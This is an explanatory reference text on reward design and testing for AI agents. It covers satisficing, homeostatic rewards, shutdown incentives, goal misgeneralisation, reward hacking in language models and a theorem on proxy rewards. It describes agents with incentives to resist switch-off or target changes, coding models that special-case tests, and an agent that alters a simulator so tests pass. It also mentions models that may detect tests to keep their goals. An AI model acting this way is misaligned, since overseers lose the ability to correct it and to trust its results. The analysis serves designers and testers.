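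*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same objection. An AI system that did its job and then stopped might find it about as easy to build a harder-working mind to do the job instead. The page also predicts that training could make a language model talk and act like a lazy person, but that the laziness wouldn't last in a system capable of work such as developing new cures. A companion page, *Can we just make it lazy?*, adds that companies have little reason to try, because neither they nor their users want a product that does less than it could. This commercial argument is plausible for chatbots but weaker for a delivery robot, whose owner only needs it to deliver what has been ordered.

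### Aiming at a value instead of a maximum

An agent with a target level still maximises how close it gets to the target. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, tries to avoid even this. Its agents have an "aspiration", a value that the expected total of some quantity should equal. Satisficing requires only that the expected total be at least that value, so an agent that maximises the quantity also meets the requirement.

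The SatisfIA project proves that an agent with a correct model of its world can meet an aspiration if and only if the target value lies between the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy can reach. One way to meet it is to toss a weighted coin and follow either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring policy. SatisfIA rejects this method because an agent that had to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, since the average of the two outcomes would be correct.

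The algorithm that the project proposes avoids such extremes by working one step at a time:

1. For every action, calculate the lowest and highest expected total that could still follow it.
2. Pick one action to aim at or below the current aspiration and another to aim at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the aspiration.
4. Once the result is known, set a new aspiration for the rest of the task, at a matching position in the range that is now possible, and repeat.

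SatisfIA illustrates this with an agent that shops for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. If the aspiration is four apples, the agent could walk and then buy one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3, or it could take public transport and always buy two packs if it arrives in time. Both plans average four apples, but the second leaves the agent with no apples a third of the time.

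Many policies usually meet the same aspiration, whereas few maximise a reward. The project aims to use this freedom to pick safe policies, for example those that vary less or change the environment less. The aspiration alone is too permissive. In the delivery robot's four-step shift, an aspiration of two parcels allows two deliveries and two rests, but it also allows a coin flip between four deliveries, which end in a rescue, and none. Under a homeostatic reward of −(parcels − 2)², the steady plan would score 0 and the coin flip −4.

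An agent that has to hit an expected total gains nothing from making the result more certain, so it has no reason to build a helper to guard the paperclips. But the aspiration still allows a plan with a guard if that plan gives the right expected total.

For a designer who uses reinforcement learning, the main obstacle is practical. The project assumes that people write the decision algorithm by hand rather than letting it emerge from training. In its basic form, it also needs a finite model of the world in which no state recurs, and the proof holds only if the model is right. Most trained agents have neither a hand-written decision algorithm nor a model anyone could check, so she can't put an aspiration in the reward function and leave it to training.

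### Switching the robot off

We can use a calculation to test the claim that agents with targets accept correction. Suppose the robot is at level 3 and someone switches it off for good. The robot's loss is the return it would have had if it had stayed on, minus its return once it is off. In the row for the finished quota, the quota applies only once and the robot has already made its last rewarded delivery. D is the distance from level 3, and the last three rewards depend only on the battery.

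| Reward | Return if left on | Return if switched off | Cost of being switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per parcel | 5.74 | 0 | 5.74 |
| Quota, already met | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −D, and "off" counts as an empty battery | 0 | −30 | 30 |
| −D, and "off" is left out of the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 − D, and "off" is left out of the reward | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The sizes of the losses can't be compared between rows, because each reward has its own units. A designer who gave ten points per parcel would raise the loss in the first row to 57.4 without changing what the robot does. Only the sign matters here. A positive loss means the robot would gain by preventing the switch-off if it had an action that did so without giving up too much reward, and a loss of zero means it wouldn't.

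So the claim holds for some homeostatic rewards and fails for others, even when the setpoint is the same. The third and fourth rows differ only in one line of code, which sets the battery level the program records when the power is off. Rewarding the fall in drive gives the same signs as −D at level 3, with a loss of 3 if "off" counts as empty and 0 if the recorded level stays where it was.

The last row shows a problem for the designer. The 3 points per step that stop a robot in trouble from running flat also make being switched off a loss. If she leaves them out, the robot is indifferent to being off at level 3 but prefers it at level 1, because charging back to the setpoint loses it 1 point and being off loses it none. If the reward is the fall in drive instead, a robot switched off at level 1 would lose the 1.9 points it could earn by charging. So whether the robot is indifferent to being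 switched off depends on its charge level at the time.

A quota that applies only once also makes the robot indifferent, without any setpoint. The combined reward doesn't, because adding a target for the battery leaves the open-ended reward for deliveries in place. At w = 10, the robot expects a reward of 47.37 from future deliveries and loses all of it.

Pihlakas also argues that because a homeostatic agent expects its targets to change, it has little reason to plan far ahead, and so little reason to defend its plans. But a designer can make an agent look less far ahead under any reward. At γ = 0.5, the one-point-per-parcel robot loses 1.75 in discounted reward by being switched off, instead of 5.74. He also suggests making "be agreeable" one of the objectives. That might well help, but the benefit would come from an explicit reward for cooperating, which a task-driven agent could have too.

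Correcting an agent can also mean changing its target. Suppose someone wants to move the robot's setpoint from 3 to 1. The robot would then deliver twice and rest at level 1. Under the old reward, −D, the deviation would be 1 at first and 2 at every later step, for a return of −19, whereas staying at level 3 has a return of 0. A robot that judged the change by its old reward would have a reason to prevent it, even though all its targets were met. Being at rest makes an agent indifferent to new tasks only if those tasks leave its existing targets unchanged.

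### Agents with needs of their own

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued for building machines that care about their own survival. They observed that people usually describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but don't ask whose goals they are. They proposed robots that have soft, sensor-filled bodies, can be harmed, and must keep themselves in working order. They argued that such a robot might have something like feelings, which would motivate it and let it judge its own behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen.

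*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, which Man wrote with Naoto Yoshida, defines vulnerability as a loop in which the agent's condition affects its ability to look after that condition. By this definition the delivery robot is barely vulnerable, because it delivers and charges as well at level 1 as at level 4, and can do nothing only at level 0. A robot that slowed down as its battery drained would be fully vulnerable, because each missed charge would make the next charge harder to reach.

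An agent that cares only about its own body might be a poor companion, so Yoshida and Man looked for conditions under which it would help another. Their simplest experiment was modelled on capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh. Two agents each have high or low energy. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. One agent, the possessor, has the food and at each step either eats or passes food to its partner, which can't act at all. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. The possessor's reward is proportional to the fall in its drive, and the experimenters compared four versions:

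| Version | Possessor observes its partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes, with a weight of 0.5 |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes, with a weight of 0.5 |

The possessor learned to share only in the versions where its partner's drive counted toward its own reward. In the two versions without this, it rarely passed food, and runs stayed short however long it trained. With affective empathy alone, it couldn't tell when its partner was hungry, so it passed food often and at random. With full empathy, it passed food mostly when its partner was hungry. Each version had 20 training runs.

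The same pattern appeared when the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a five-position corridor and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. It appeared again in an open field where both agents could move, but an accident could immobilize either one until the other brought it food. Agents that shared a drive learned to bring the food.

Seeing a partner's need doesn't create a wish to meet it, because observations aren't part of the reward. Whether an agent shares depends on the weight its reward gives to its partner's drive, which Yoshida and Man set to 0.5. Low energy raises an agent's drive by 2.94. When the possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low, passing food lowers the shared drive by 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47, with a 10% risk of raising the possessor's own drive by 2.94, an expected increase of 0.29. An agent looking one step ahead would therefore share at any weight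 above 0.1. When both are low, eating lowers the drive by 2.94 and passing lowers it by only 1.47, so the possessor eats first. At a weight above 1, it would feed its partner first. Yoshida and Man tested only 0.5, but a designer who used their reward would be choosing how selfish her agent is when she set the weight, just as setting w determined how hard the delivery robot works.

The form of the reward also partly explains why the selfish possessor is indifferent to its partner. Under a reward for the fall in drive, ending the run counts the same as staying in the final condition forever, so a well-fed possessor loses nothing when its partner's collapse ends the run for both of them. If Yoshida and Man had instead given it a point for every step it spent in good health, it would have had an instrumental reason to keep its partner alive. The experiments therefore support shared drives as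 one way to get helpful behaviour, but don't show whether they are the only way.

In those experiments the simulation gave the possessor its partner's energy level directly. Real agents have to infer it, so Yoshida and Man added a test in which the possessor did too. A fixed network turned each agent's energy into five visible numbers, a stand-in for facial expression. The possessor learned to decode its own energy from its own five numbers, then applied the same decoder to its partner's. The table gives the average length of a run in the corridor, with 95% confidence intervals. In runs where the possessor could observe its partner's condition, it saw the decoded energy level.

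| Version | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective empathy | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full empathy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Training the decoder clearly helped when agents had full empathy. When they had affective empathy, the intervals overlap, so the benefit is uncertain. An untrained decoder also lengthened runs, even though its estimates are meaningless. Yoshida and Man hadn't expected this, and they leave the reason to further work.

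The method works only if both agents express the same condition in the same way. That is reasonable for two monkeys but not for a robot and a person, since a robot can't learn what a human frown means from its own battery level. A robot whose drive depended on a person's expression could also lower that drive by getting the person to smile without improving their condition. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated partners' expressions always matched their energy.

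### Whether goals require self-maintenance

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further than Man and Damasio. In work such as *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), he developed the philosophical argument that a machine without needs has no goals of its own. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has a stake in reaching it, because it has to keep rebuilding itself from sugar to stay active. It also has to detect when things are going badly and respond before it dies. A robot that heads for a charger has no such stake, because its designer decided that charge is good and could reverse a sign in the program to make it avoid chargers just as reliably.

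By this standard, a homeostatic reward isn't enough to give the delivery robot goals of its own. The reward depends on a number in memory, so if someone connected a thermometer in place of the battery gauge, the program would regulate temperature in the same way until the battery ran out. Unlike a growing bacterium, the robot also doesn't make its own parts, so people have to replace whatever wears out.

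The argument is strongest on what makes a goal belong to the agent, but it is much less useful for predicting behaviour. A chess program doesn't maintain anything, yet it finds another way to win when its opponent blocks the first, and the opponent can predict its moves better by assuming that it is trying to win. The designer needs to predict what her robot will keep bringing about when circumstances change, and she can do that without settling whether the goal is really the robot's.

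If Di Paolo is right, though, giving machines goals of their own means giving them something to lose, and this has a drawback. For a robot with a task reward, staying charged is only an instrumental goal, which disappears when the task is done, as it did for the robot that had met its quota. For a vulnerable machine, survival is a final goal. It remains when there is no work left, and it conflicts with the off switch whenever being off counts as harm. Leaving "off" out of the reward would remove the conflict, but a machine indifferent to being off would lack part of the concern for itself that the proposal was meant to provide.

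A shared drive could offset this only up to a point. Suppose the robot counts being off as a deviation of 3 and gives a person's distress a weight of 0.5. It would accept being switched off only if leaving it on caused the person more than 6 units of distress at every step. A designer could raise the weight, but she would have to do so before knowing what the dispute was about.

Needs of this kind make most sense for a machine that has to survive where nobody can reach it, such as a probe on another planet, and for research into how feelings work. The delivery robot works in a building where people can charge it. One point per parcel already gives it a reason to recharge, and a mild penalty for moving away from battery level 3 gives it a safe margin. If she would rather have a robot that stops when the work is done, she can set targets of no undelivered orders and a battery level of 3, provided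 she deliberately chooses what the program records when the power is off.

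## Testing what the trained agent pursues

Suppose the simplest reward, one point per parcel, expresses exactly what the designer wants, and she trains the robot until its return stops rising. She still can't be sure what the robot pursues, because its return only measures how well it did in the situations that occurred in training.

### Policies that earn the same return in training

Suppose she trains the robot with a worn battery that holds at most two levels of charge. The best policy is to deliver at level 2 and charge at level 1. Levels 3 and 4 never occur, so the robot could take any of its three actions at either level without changing its return. Nine policies are therefore equally good in training. She then fits a new battery, and the robot starts work at level 4. The table shows three of the nine policies, with γ = 0.9.

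| Action at 4 | Action at 3 | What the robot does with the new battery | Return | What it seems to pursue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Deliver | Works down to level 1, then alternates between 1 and 2 | 6.16 | Parcels |
| Deliver | Charge | Alternates between 4 and 3 | 5.26 | Parcels, with a nearly full battery |
| Charge | Charge | Stays on the charger forever | 0 | A full battery |

If the policy is a neural network, its behaviour at levels 3 and 4 depends on how it generalises from levels 1 and 2. "Deliver unless the level is 1" and "deliver only if the level is 2" both fit the training perfectly. The first rule produces the top row of the table and the second produces the bottom row. The reward function ranks the top row highest, but this didn't affect the robot because no training run reached levels 3 or 4.

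### Reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a network during training, a bit like a chisel, and that the resulting agent need not want reward. He thinks many people misunderstand this and assume that an agent trained to maximise reward will end up wanting it.

REINFORCE, one of the simplest learning algorithms, shows what he means. After a run, it adjusts the policy's parameters for each action a that the agent took in a state s:

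change in parameters = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here G is the return that followed the action, α is a small learning rate, and the last term is the direction that makes the action more likely in that state. Suppose α is 0.1 and the robot at level 1 is equally likely to charge or deliver, ignoring the option to rest. If it charges and then gets a return of 4.74, the update raises the probability of charging from 50% to about 62%. If it instead delivers and stops, for a return of 1, the update lowers the probability of charging from 50% to 47.5%. Both updates make the action the robot took more likely, but the higher return does so by more, so over many runs the robot comes to charge.

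The return of 4.74 determines the size of the update and is not used again. The policy takes the battery level as input, and nothing in the policy has to represent reward.

Turner concludes that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning won't come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Turner also concludes that a reward function shouldn't be read as a utility function, which measures how good outcomes are. This is compatible with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, who built a reward function out of utilities. Their theorem is about how a designer can express her preferences, whereas Turner's claim is about what happens to the network.

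He also says he would be wrong about a particular agent if it were a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, it would choose the reward over the pizza. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent reward internally, so a tester can check for a reward optimizer from behaviour alone. Suppose a scanner in each office registers the delivery robot's parcels and issues the reward. A reward optimizer would go to a scanner that registers parcels even when there are none, and would skip an office where the scanner is off.

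#### Replies to Turner

Some agents do consult a reward function when they act. A chess program that searches ahead and scores the positions it finds chooses moves by their predicted reward, so reward seems to be its target. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting his argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. These include REINFORCE and PPO, which is widely used to train language models. But the type of algorithm doesn't determine what the agent pursues. A model-free method might produce a network that has learned to plan for reward, and a planning agent might pursue a poor learned estimate of its reward.

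A second reply is that training searches for policies with a high return, whatever those policies are trying to do. If seeking reward directly earns more than doing the task, training should favour it. The strength of this reply depends on what the agent tries during training. Suppose the robot could wave the same parcel in front of a scanner forever and earn 1 at every step without using any charge. Its return would be 10, compared with 6.16 for delivering parcels from a full battery. If the robot never tries this, no update can strengthen the behaviour, and the robot will keep delivering parcels. If it tries it a few times, the updates will soon make it a habit. Even then, the robot may have learned only to exploit one kind of scanner, not a general tendency to seek reward.

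Whether the agent is still learning also matters. *Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates the process that shapes an agent's dispositions from the process that chooses its actions. After training ends, only the second process continues. In people and other agents that never stop learning, both happen at once. A robot with a fixed policy may therefore pursue something that no longer brings it reward. A robot that keeps learning could still discover the scanner trick years later.

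Turner's argument shows that we can't conclude an agent wants reward just because we trained it on reward. Trained agents might still become reward optimizers, and the replies to Turner give some idea of when, but the designer has to test an agent to find out whether it has become one.

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) reports the best-known demonstration that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must get past monsters and other obstacles and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. The agent was then tested on levels with the coin somewhere else.

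The agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it usually went to the right end of the level and often ignored the coin. In training, getting the coin and reaching the end had always led to the same reward, and the agent had learned something closer to reaching the end.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the failure much less common. The delivery robot shows why such a small percentage can help. If every parcel in training goes to the office at the end of the corridor, a robot that always drives to the end earns 1 per trip, the same as one that reads the address, however long training lasts. If 2% of parcels go elsewhere, the robot that ignores addresses averages 0.98. Over long training, this small but consistent difference can teach the robot to read the address.

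In another of their environments, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had more chests than keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. They had come to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake. A delivery robot that never had enough charge in training could likewise learn to value charging for its own sake.

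The experiment used small networks trained from scratch on games, so we can't infer from it how often larger systems fail like this. It does show a useful difference between goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking. When a CoinRun agent runs past the coin, its reward falls, so a tester who moves the coin and watches the score will notice the failure. Watching the score won't reveal reward hacking, because an agent that hacks its reward keeps a high score.

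### Reward hacking in language models

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. A coding model might receive a reward when its code passes a set of tests. It would receive the same reward for code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers without solving the problem.

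Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from more than 100 researchers in *AI Finds A Way*. Sixteen of the accounts are new and told by the scientists involved. The examples include an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to appear to have succeeded, and systems that got around human oversight of physical tasks. Dharna, Lu and colleagues conclude that training on internet-scale data hasn't removed the old problems with reward and can make them worse, because more capable models have more ways to exploit a flaw.

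The collection concentrates on misbehaviour that researchers came across while working on something else, and mostly leaves out staged tests. This makes it good evidence that such behaviour arises without anyone looking for it. But people choose anecdotes for being surprising, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened, so a designer can't use the collection to estimate how likely her own model is to misbehave.

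#### The same reward with a different prompt

If reward strengthens whatever produced a behaviour, what a model learns from a reward should depend on why it behaved that way, or at least on what it was responding to. Work on "inoculation prompting", described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, tests something close to this. The trainer requests the unwanted behaviour in the prompts used during training, then returns to ordinary prompts afterwards.

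For the coding model, the training prompt might say that only passing the tests matters and that special-casing them is fine. Cheating still earns the same reward, but the model is now following an instruction, so the update strengthens cheating on request more than cheating in general. Under ordinary prompts, the model should cheat less than if it had learned to cheat without the instruction.

The idea has some support. Anthropic's blog cites 2025 work by Azarbal and colleagues, who found that using the method during reinforcement learning can reduce reward hacking. It also cites Tan and colleagues, who used the method to teach a model one of two traits that appeared together in the training data. They also found that it can prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

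These results fit Turner's picture well, because the reward alone can't explain the difference. The prompting also has practical limits. A good prompt may be hard to choose in advance, because how strongly it elicits the behaviour before training only roughly predicts how well it will work. In some cases the benefit shrank when the model went through the training data more times. The trainer also has to know which behaviour to name in the prompt, which is difficult if she hasn't yet found the hack.

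#### Cheating after repeated failure

A model may also hack its reward only under certain conditions. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta cite a 2026 study by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which identified patterns of activity inside a language model that correspond to emotion concepts such as desperation and calm. When the model repeatedly failed to pass software tests, it sometimes cheated, and the desperation pattern was part of the cause.

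A tester who gives a model only problems it can solve may never see it cheat. She should also include problems that are too hard or have no honest solution, and let the model fail several times. Whether the model feels anything doesn't matter for this test.

### Language models with targets to keep

Pihlakas had argued that agents with several target levels would be safer than agents that maximise. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested whether current language models can keep to target levels, using four text-only tasks of 100 steps each. At every step, the model saw the rules, the current state, and the full history of its actions and rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

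| Task | What the model decides | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | How much to harvest from a stock that regrows | Harvest steadily and keep the stock high |
| One target | How much to add to a level that drifts at random | Keep the level near its target |
| Two targets | The same, for two independent levels | Keep both levels near their targets |
| Two growing totals | How to divide up to 10 units between two totals | Keep the totals roughly equal |

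Pihlakas and Kuriakose first released the work in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Both versions cover only two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. These are small models from 2024, far weaker than today's best systems. Each model had ten trials per task.

In the sustainability task, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which slowed regrowth, and GPT-4o mini harvested too little. In one trial, GPT-4o mini ended up repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units while the stock was at its maximum of 20. Under the published formula, it could have taken 5 units at every step and the stock would have regrown to 20 each time.

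Both models largely succeeded with a single target. With two targets, they often started well and then drove one level far past its target. In the most extreme trial, GPT-4o mini began overfilling level B at step 8. From step 31 it added 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and the additions kept growing, with a few interruptions, until they reached 325 units at a time. Level B finished 10,978 units above its target of 100, while level A was only 3 units above its own target.

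The reward gave the model no reason to do this. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but once a level was more than 10 units from its target, it lost 10 points for every unit of the deviation. When it added 325 units at step 99, it gained 325 points and lost 109,840. Random drift lowers each level by about 1 unit per step on average, so an agent that maximized its points could gain a little by keeping the levels near the top of the allowed band, but would never leave the band on purpose. Reward hacking can't explain the failure, since a model that hacks a reward gets a high score.

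The models failed in a similar way in the task with two growing totals. The reward for adding to a total shrank as the total grew, and the models lost points for imbalance between the totals. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into total A at every step from step 11 on. At the last step it gained less than 1 point from harvesting and lost 460 for the imbalance. Adding a hint about balance to the instructions notably improved the results, but even then GPT-4o mini put everything into one total from step 6 to the end of one trial.

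#### What the models might have been doing

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, an agent that pushes one quantity up without limit and ignores everything else. They suggest several possible explanations. The models may default to maximising under uncertainty. Their training may have added up different objectives in a way that rewards doing very well on one while neglecting the rest. Long repetitive tasks may shift their internal activity into an unusual state. Or the models may continue the pattern of their own recent answers.

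A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours the last explanation, and some of the published logs support it. A system trained to predict text would be likely to continue the sequence 15, 20, 25, 30, 35. In another trial, GPT-4o mini pushed level B more than 200 units above its target, then added 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units over eight steps. Continuing a sequence explains both trials. A maximiser would have had no reason to count down, and a model trying to return to the target would have added nothing.

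Copying doesn't explain why the models managed a single target, where they also had a history of their own answers to copy. The *BioBlue* abstract leaves this open. Researchers could test for copying by removing the history and showing the model only the rules and the current state, which contain everything it needs. Copying would be the likely cause if the runaway behaviour stopped, but if it continued, it would be more plausible that models fall back on maximising.

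These explanations predict different behaviour in other situations. If someone blocks one way of raising B, a model that pursues a higher level of B should find another, while a model that is continuing a number sequence has no reason to look for one. The experiments didn't test this, so they don't establish that a runaway goal caused the runaway behaviour.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose set out to describe types of failure and chose the published extracts to illustrate them. They report no total scores or failure rates, although the raw logs are public. More importantly for a designer, the models weren't trained on a homeostatic reward. They received their targets and rewards as text, which didn't change their weights. The results therefore concern how well a language model follows instructions over a long task, and they don't show what an agent would learn from a homeostatic reward.

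### Agents trained on a target level

Pihlakas's earlier gridworld tests do involve training. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 area and eats, and in some versions it also has to drink, avoid danger or keep to target levels. Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms for about a million steps per trial, with 100 trials each, and tested them on layouts they hadn't seen. He compared them with an agent that acts at random and one that follows handwritten rules. The table gives average scores, with ranges across the three network designs he tried with each algorithm. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network.

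| Environment | Random | DQN | PPO | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, more is better | 0.85 | 19.86 to 19.88 | 4.47 to 9.46 | 19.90 |
| Food, with dangerous tiles | −1.15 | 19.47 to 19.81 | −0.98 to 10.06 | 19.89 |
| Food, with a target level | −90.75 | −91.56 to −90.68 | −92.35 to −92.28 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, with target levels | −181.76 | −184.37 to −182.10 | −184.61 to −184.48 | 16.12 |

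DQN was almost perfect when more food was always better. With a target level instead, neither DQN nor any other learning agent did better than chance. Using the same layout for training and testing helped only a little, with a best score of −72.91 for food alone.

Standard algorithms can learn homeostatic goals, as Yoshida and colleagues showed with simulated animals. Their animals had up to 150 times as much training, and were rewarded for each fall in drive, which gives quicker feedback than a penalty for being off target. A million steps with a different reward may not have been enough to learn these goals.

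We also can't tell from the scores what the agents did instead. With fixed layouts, two of the three networks trained with a third algorithm, A2C, scored −92.75 for food alone, and all three scored exactly double that, −185.50, for food and drink. GPT-4o mini got the same two scores in the changing layouts. These agents probably all behaved in the same unvarying way, perhaps never eating or drinking. Starving and gorging are opposite failures, but the published tables combine them into a single score, even though the environment records shortage and excess separately.

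Reference scores need checking too. In a version where food regrows more slowly when little is left, the random agent scored 9.04 and the handwritten rules only 0.64. The random agent took so long to find the food that the food had time to spread across the map. The highest score among the trained agents was 5.88, which would look excellent if compared only with the handwritten rules, even though it is well below the random agent's score.

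Pihlakas mentions that in some experiments DQN did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. At that rate, a tester who runs ten trials has a 60% chance of seeing no failure, and she needs 59 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Each trial means training a new agent, so testing one trained agent 59 times is not equivalent.

### Testing the delivery robot

The designer can start by listing what the robot might have learned to pursue besides delivering parcels. Good candidates are the reward signal itself, anything that always accompanied reward in training, and any instrumental goal the robot had to meet repeatedly. For each candidate, she sets up a situation in which pursuing it and delivering parcels require different actions.

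| Suspected goal | Test situation | Sign that the robot pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner readings | One office needs a parcel but its scanner is off; another scanner gives readings without a parcel | It goes to the faulty scanner |
| The end of the corridor | The parcel is for an office halfway along | It drives past the office |
| A full battery | The battery is at level 4 and a parcel is waiting | It stays on the charger |

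A single wrong turn could be a habit or a navigation error. If the robot drives past the office, she can block the corridor and see whether it looks for another way to the end. A robot that does so is pursuing the end of the corridor in the sense used in this reference, and one that stops or wanders probably isn't. She should also turn off learning during the tests, or the robot may pick up new habits from them.

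Test runs have to be long. In the trial where GPT-4o mini later counted down from 10 to 3, it kept both levels close to their targets for the first 41 steps, so it would have passed a 40-step test. For the delivery robot, a sensible minimum is a full working shift that includes periods with a slow charger or no parcels, because these conditions may be common in use but rare in training.

She should keep separate records of parcels delivered, scanner readings, battery level and rescues, and look at individual runs before averaging anything. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta found the logs of single runs much more informative than their averages. Failures started at different steps, and some runs maximised A while others maximised B, so averaging made the two look balanced. If nine runs end exactly on target and one ends 10,978 units above it, the average is about 1,098 above, though no run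 ended near that value. If half of a fleet of robots are at battery level 4 and half at level 2, the average is exactly the setpoint of 3, though no robot is at that level.

Passing these tests doesn't rule out a goal that nobody thought to list. A capable language model is harder to test than the robot because it might detect the test and behave differently to keep its goals from being changed.

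If the robot fails a test, the designer can add similar situations to its training, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. She then needs a new test, because a robot trained on parcels for the office halfway along may have learned either to read addresses or to stop at two places instead of one. She could find out which by giving it a parcel for a third office.

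## Judging the risk of a reward fixed in advance

The designer can test only the robot she has, in situations she has thought of. If she leaves the reward as it is, a later, far more capable agent may find ways to earn it that her tests didn't cover. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, optimising a reward fixed in advance leads to catastrophe unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants.

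### The order of events

In this model, an outcome is everything that happens once the agent starts work. The true reward r* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, but the designer gives the agent a proxy reward r̂ instead. The agent then learns perfectly which outcomes each policy would lead to in its environment, and adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer therefore has to rank the outcomes before anyone knows which of them are possible.

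Both rewards are what Marklund and colleagues call consequentialist, meaning that they depend only on outcomes. A deontological reward depends on the actions themselves, for example on how closely they match what a person would do. The earlier reward of 1 for taking the prescribed action at each battery level was deontological. The theorem doesn't cover such rewards. Consequentialist rewards are appealing because a designer could use one to train an agent to cure cancer without knowing how to cure it.

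### What counts as a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophe compares the agent with two baselines. One is the contemporary value, V₀, which is the highest expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network achieves roughly this value, because it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.

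The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward from fully optimising a reward that contains no information about those preferences. Suppose the humanoid robot were superintelligent and its reward were the score an untrained network gave its camera images. It would do whatever produced high-scoring images, and the world might look very different afterwards.

The safety threshold V† can be no higher than V₀ and no lower than V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the unrelated reward. Performance below V† counts as catastrophic. If the designer sets V† equal to V₀, this includes an agent only slightly worse than a useless one, so "catastrophic" needn't mean a disaster in the everyday sense. How bad the outcome is depends on how far V̄ lies below V₀, and the paper assumes this gap is large without proving it.

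Its main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The contemporary value is the grid's value under its present human managers. An agent that changed code at random would almost never get a change accepted, so it could do little harm. A very capable agent rewarded for few outages and good results in simulation tests might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count would fall while the risk of a huge blackout rose. The designer could rule out this trick once she thought of it, but there may be too many others to list.

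### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are also independent of what is attainable. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information, the number of bits that the proxy contains about the true reward. If the agent builds its proxy from a message of fixed length, such as a file of human ratings, the message must be at least that many bits long.

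The factor d is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For two yes-or-no events with probabilities a and b, it is

d(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Here it measures how much better than an unrelated reward the proxy has to be. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer fixes the reward before she knows which environment the agent will face. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The highest attainability of any outcome is p. If p is small, the designer can't name only one good outcome, because it will probably be impossible. She needs a contingency plan with roughly 1/p safe outcomes.

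A simple case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. One in a hundred outcomes is safe, each is attainable with probability one in a million, and the threshold is 0.5.

1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, and pick one group at random. Only the outcomes in that group are attainable.
2. The agent will choose the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group is attainable, so the proxy must do well in the average group.
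3. Without any information, the top outcome in a group is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.33 bits.
4. The groups are independent, so the bits add up to about 2.3 million.

The general formula includes the σ̄ term, which this case doesn't need, and gives a weaker bound of about 1.1 million bits.

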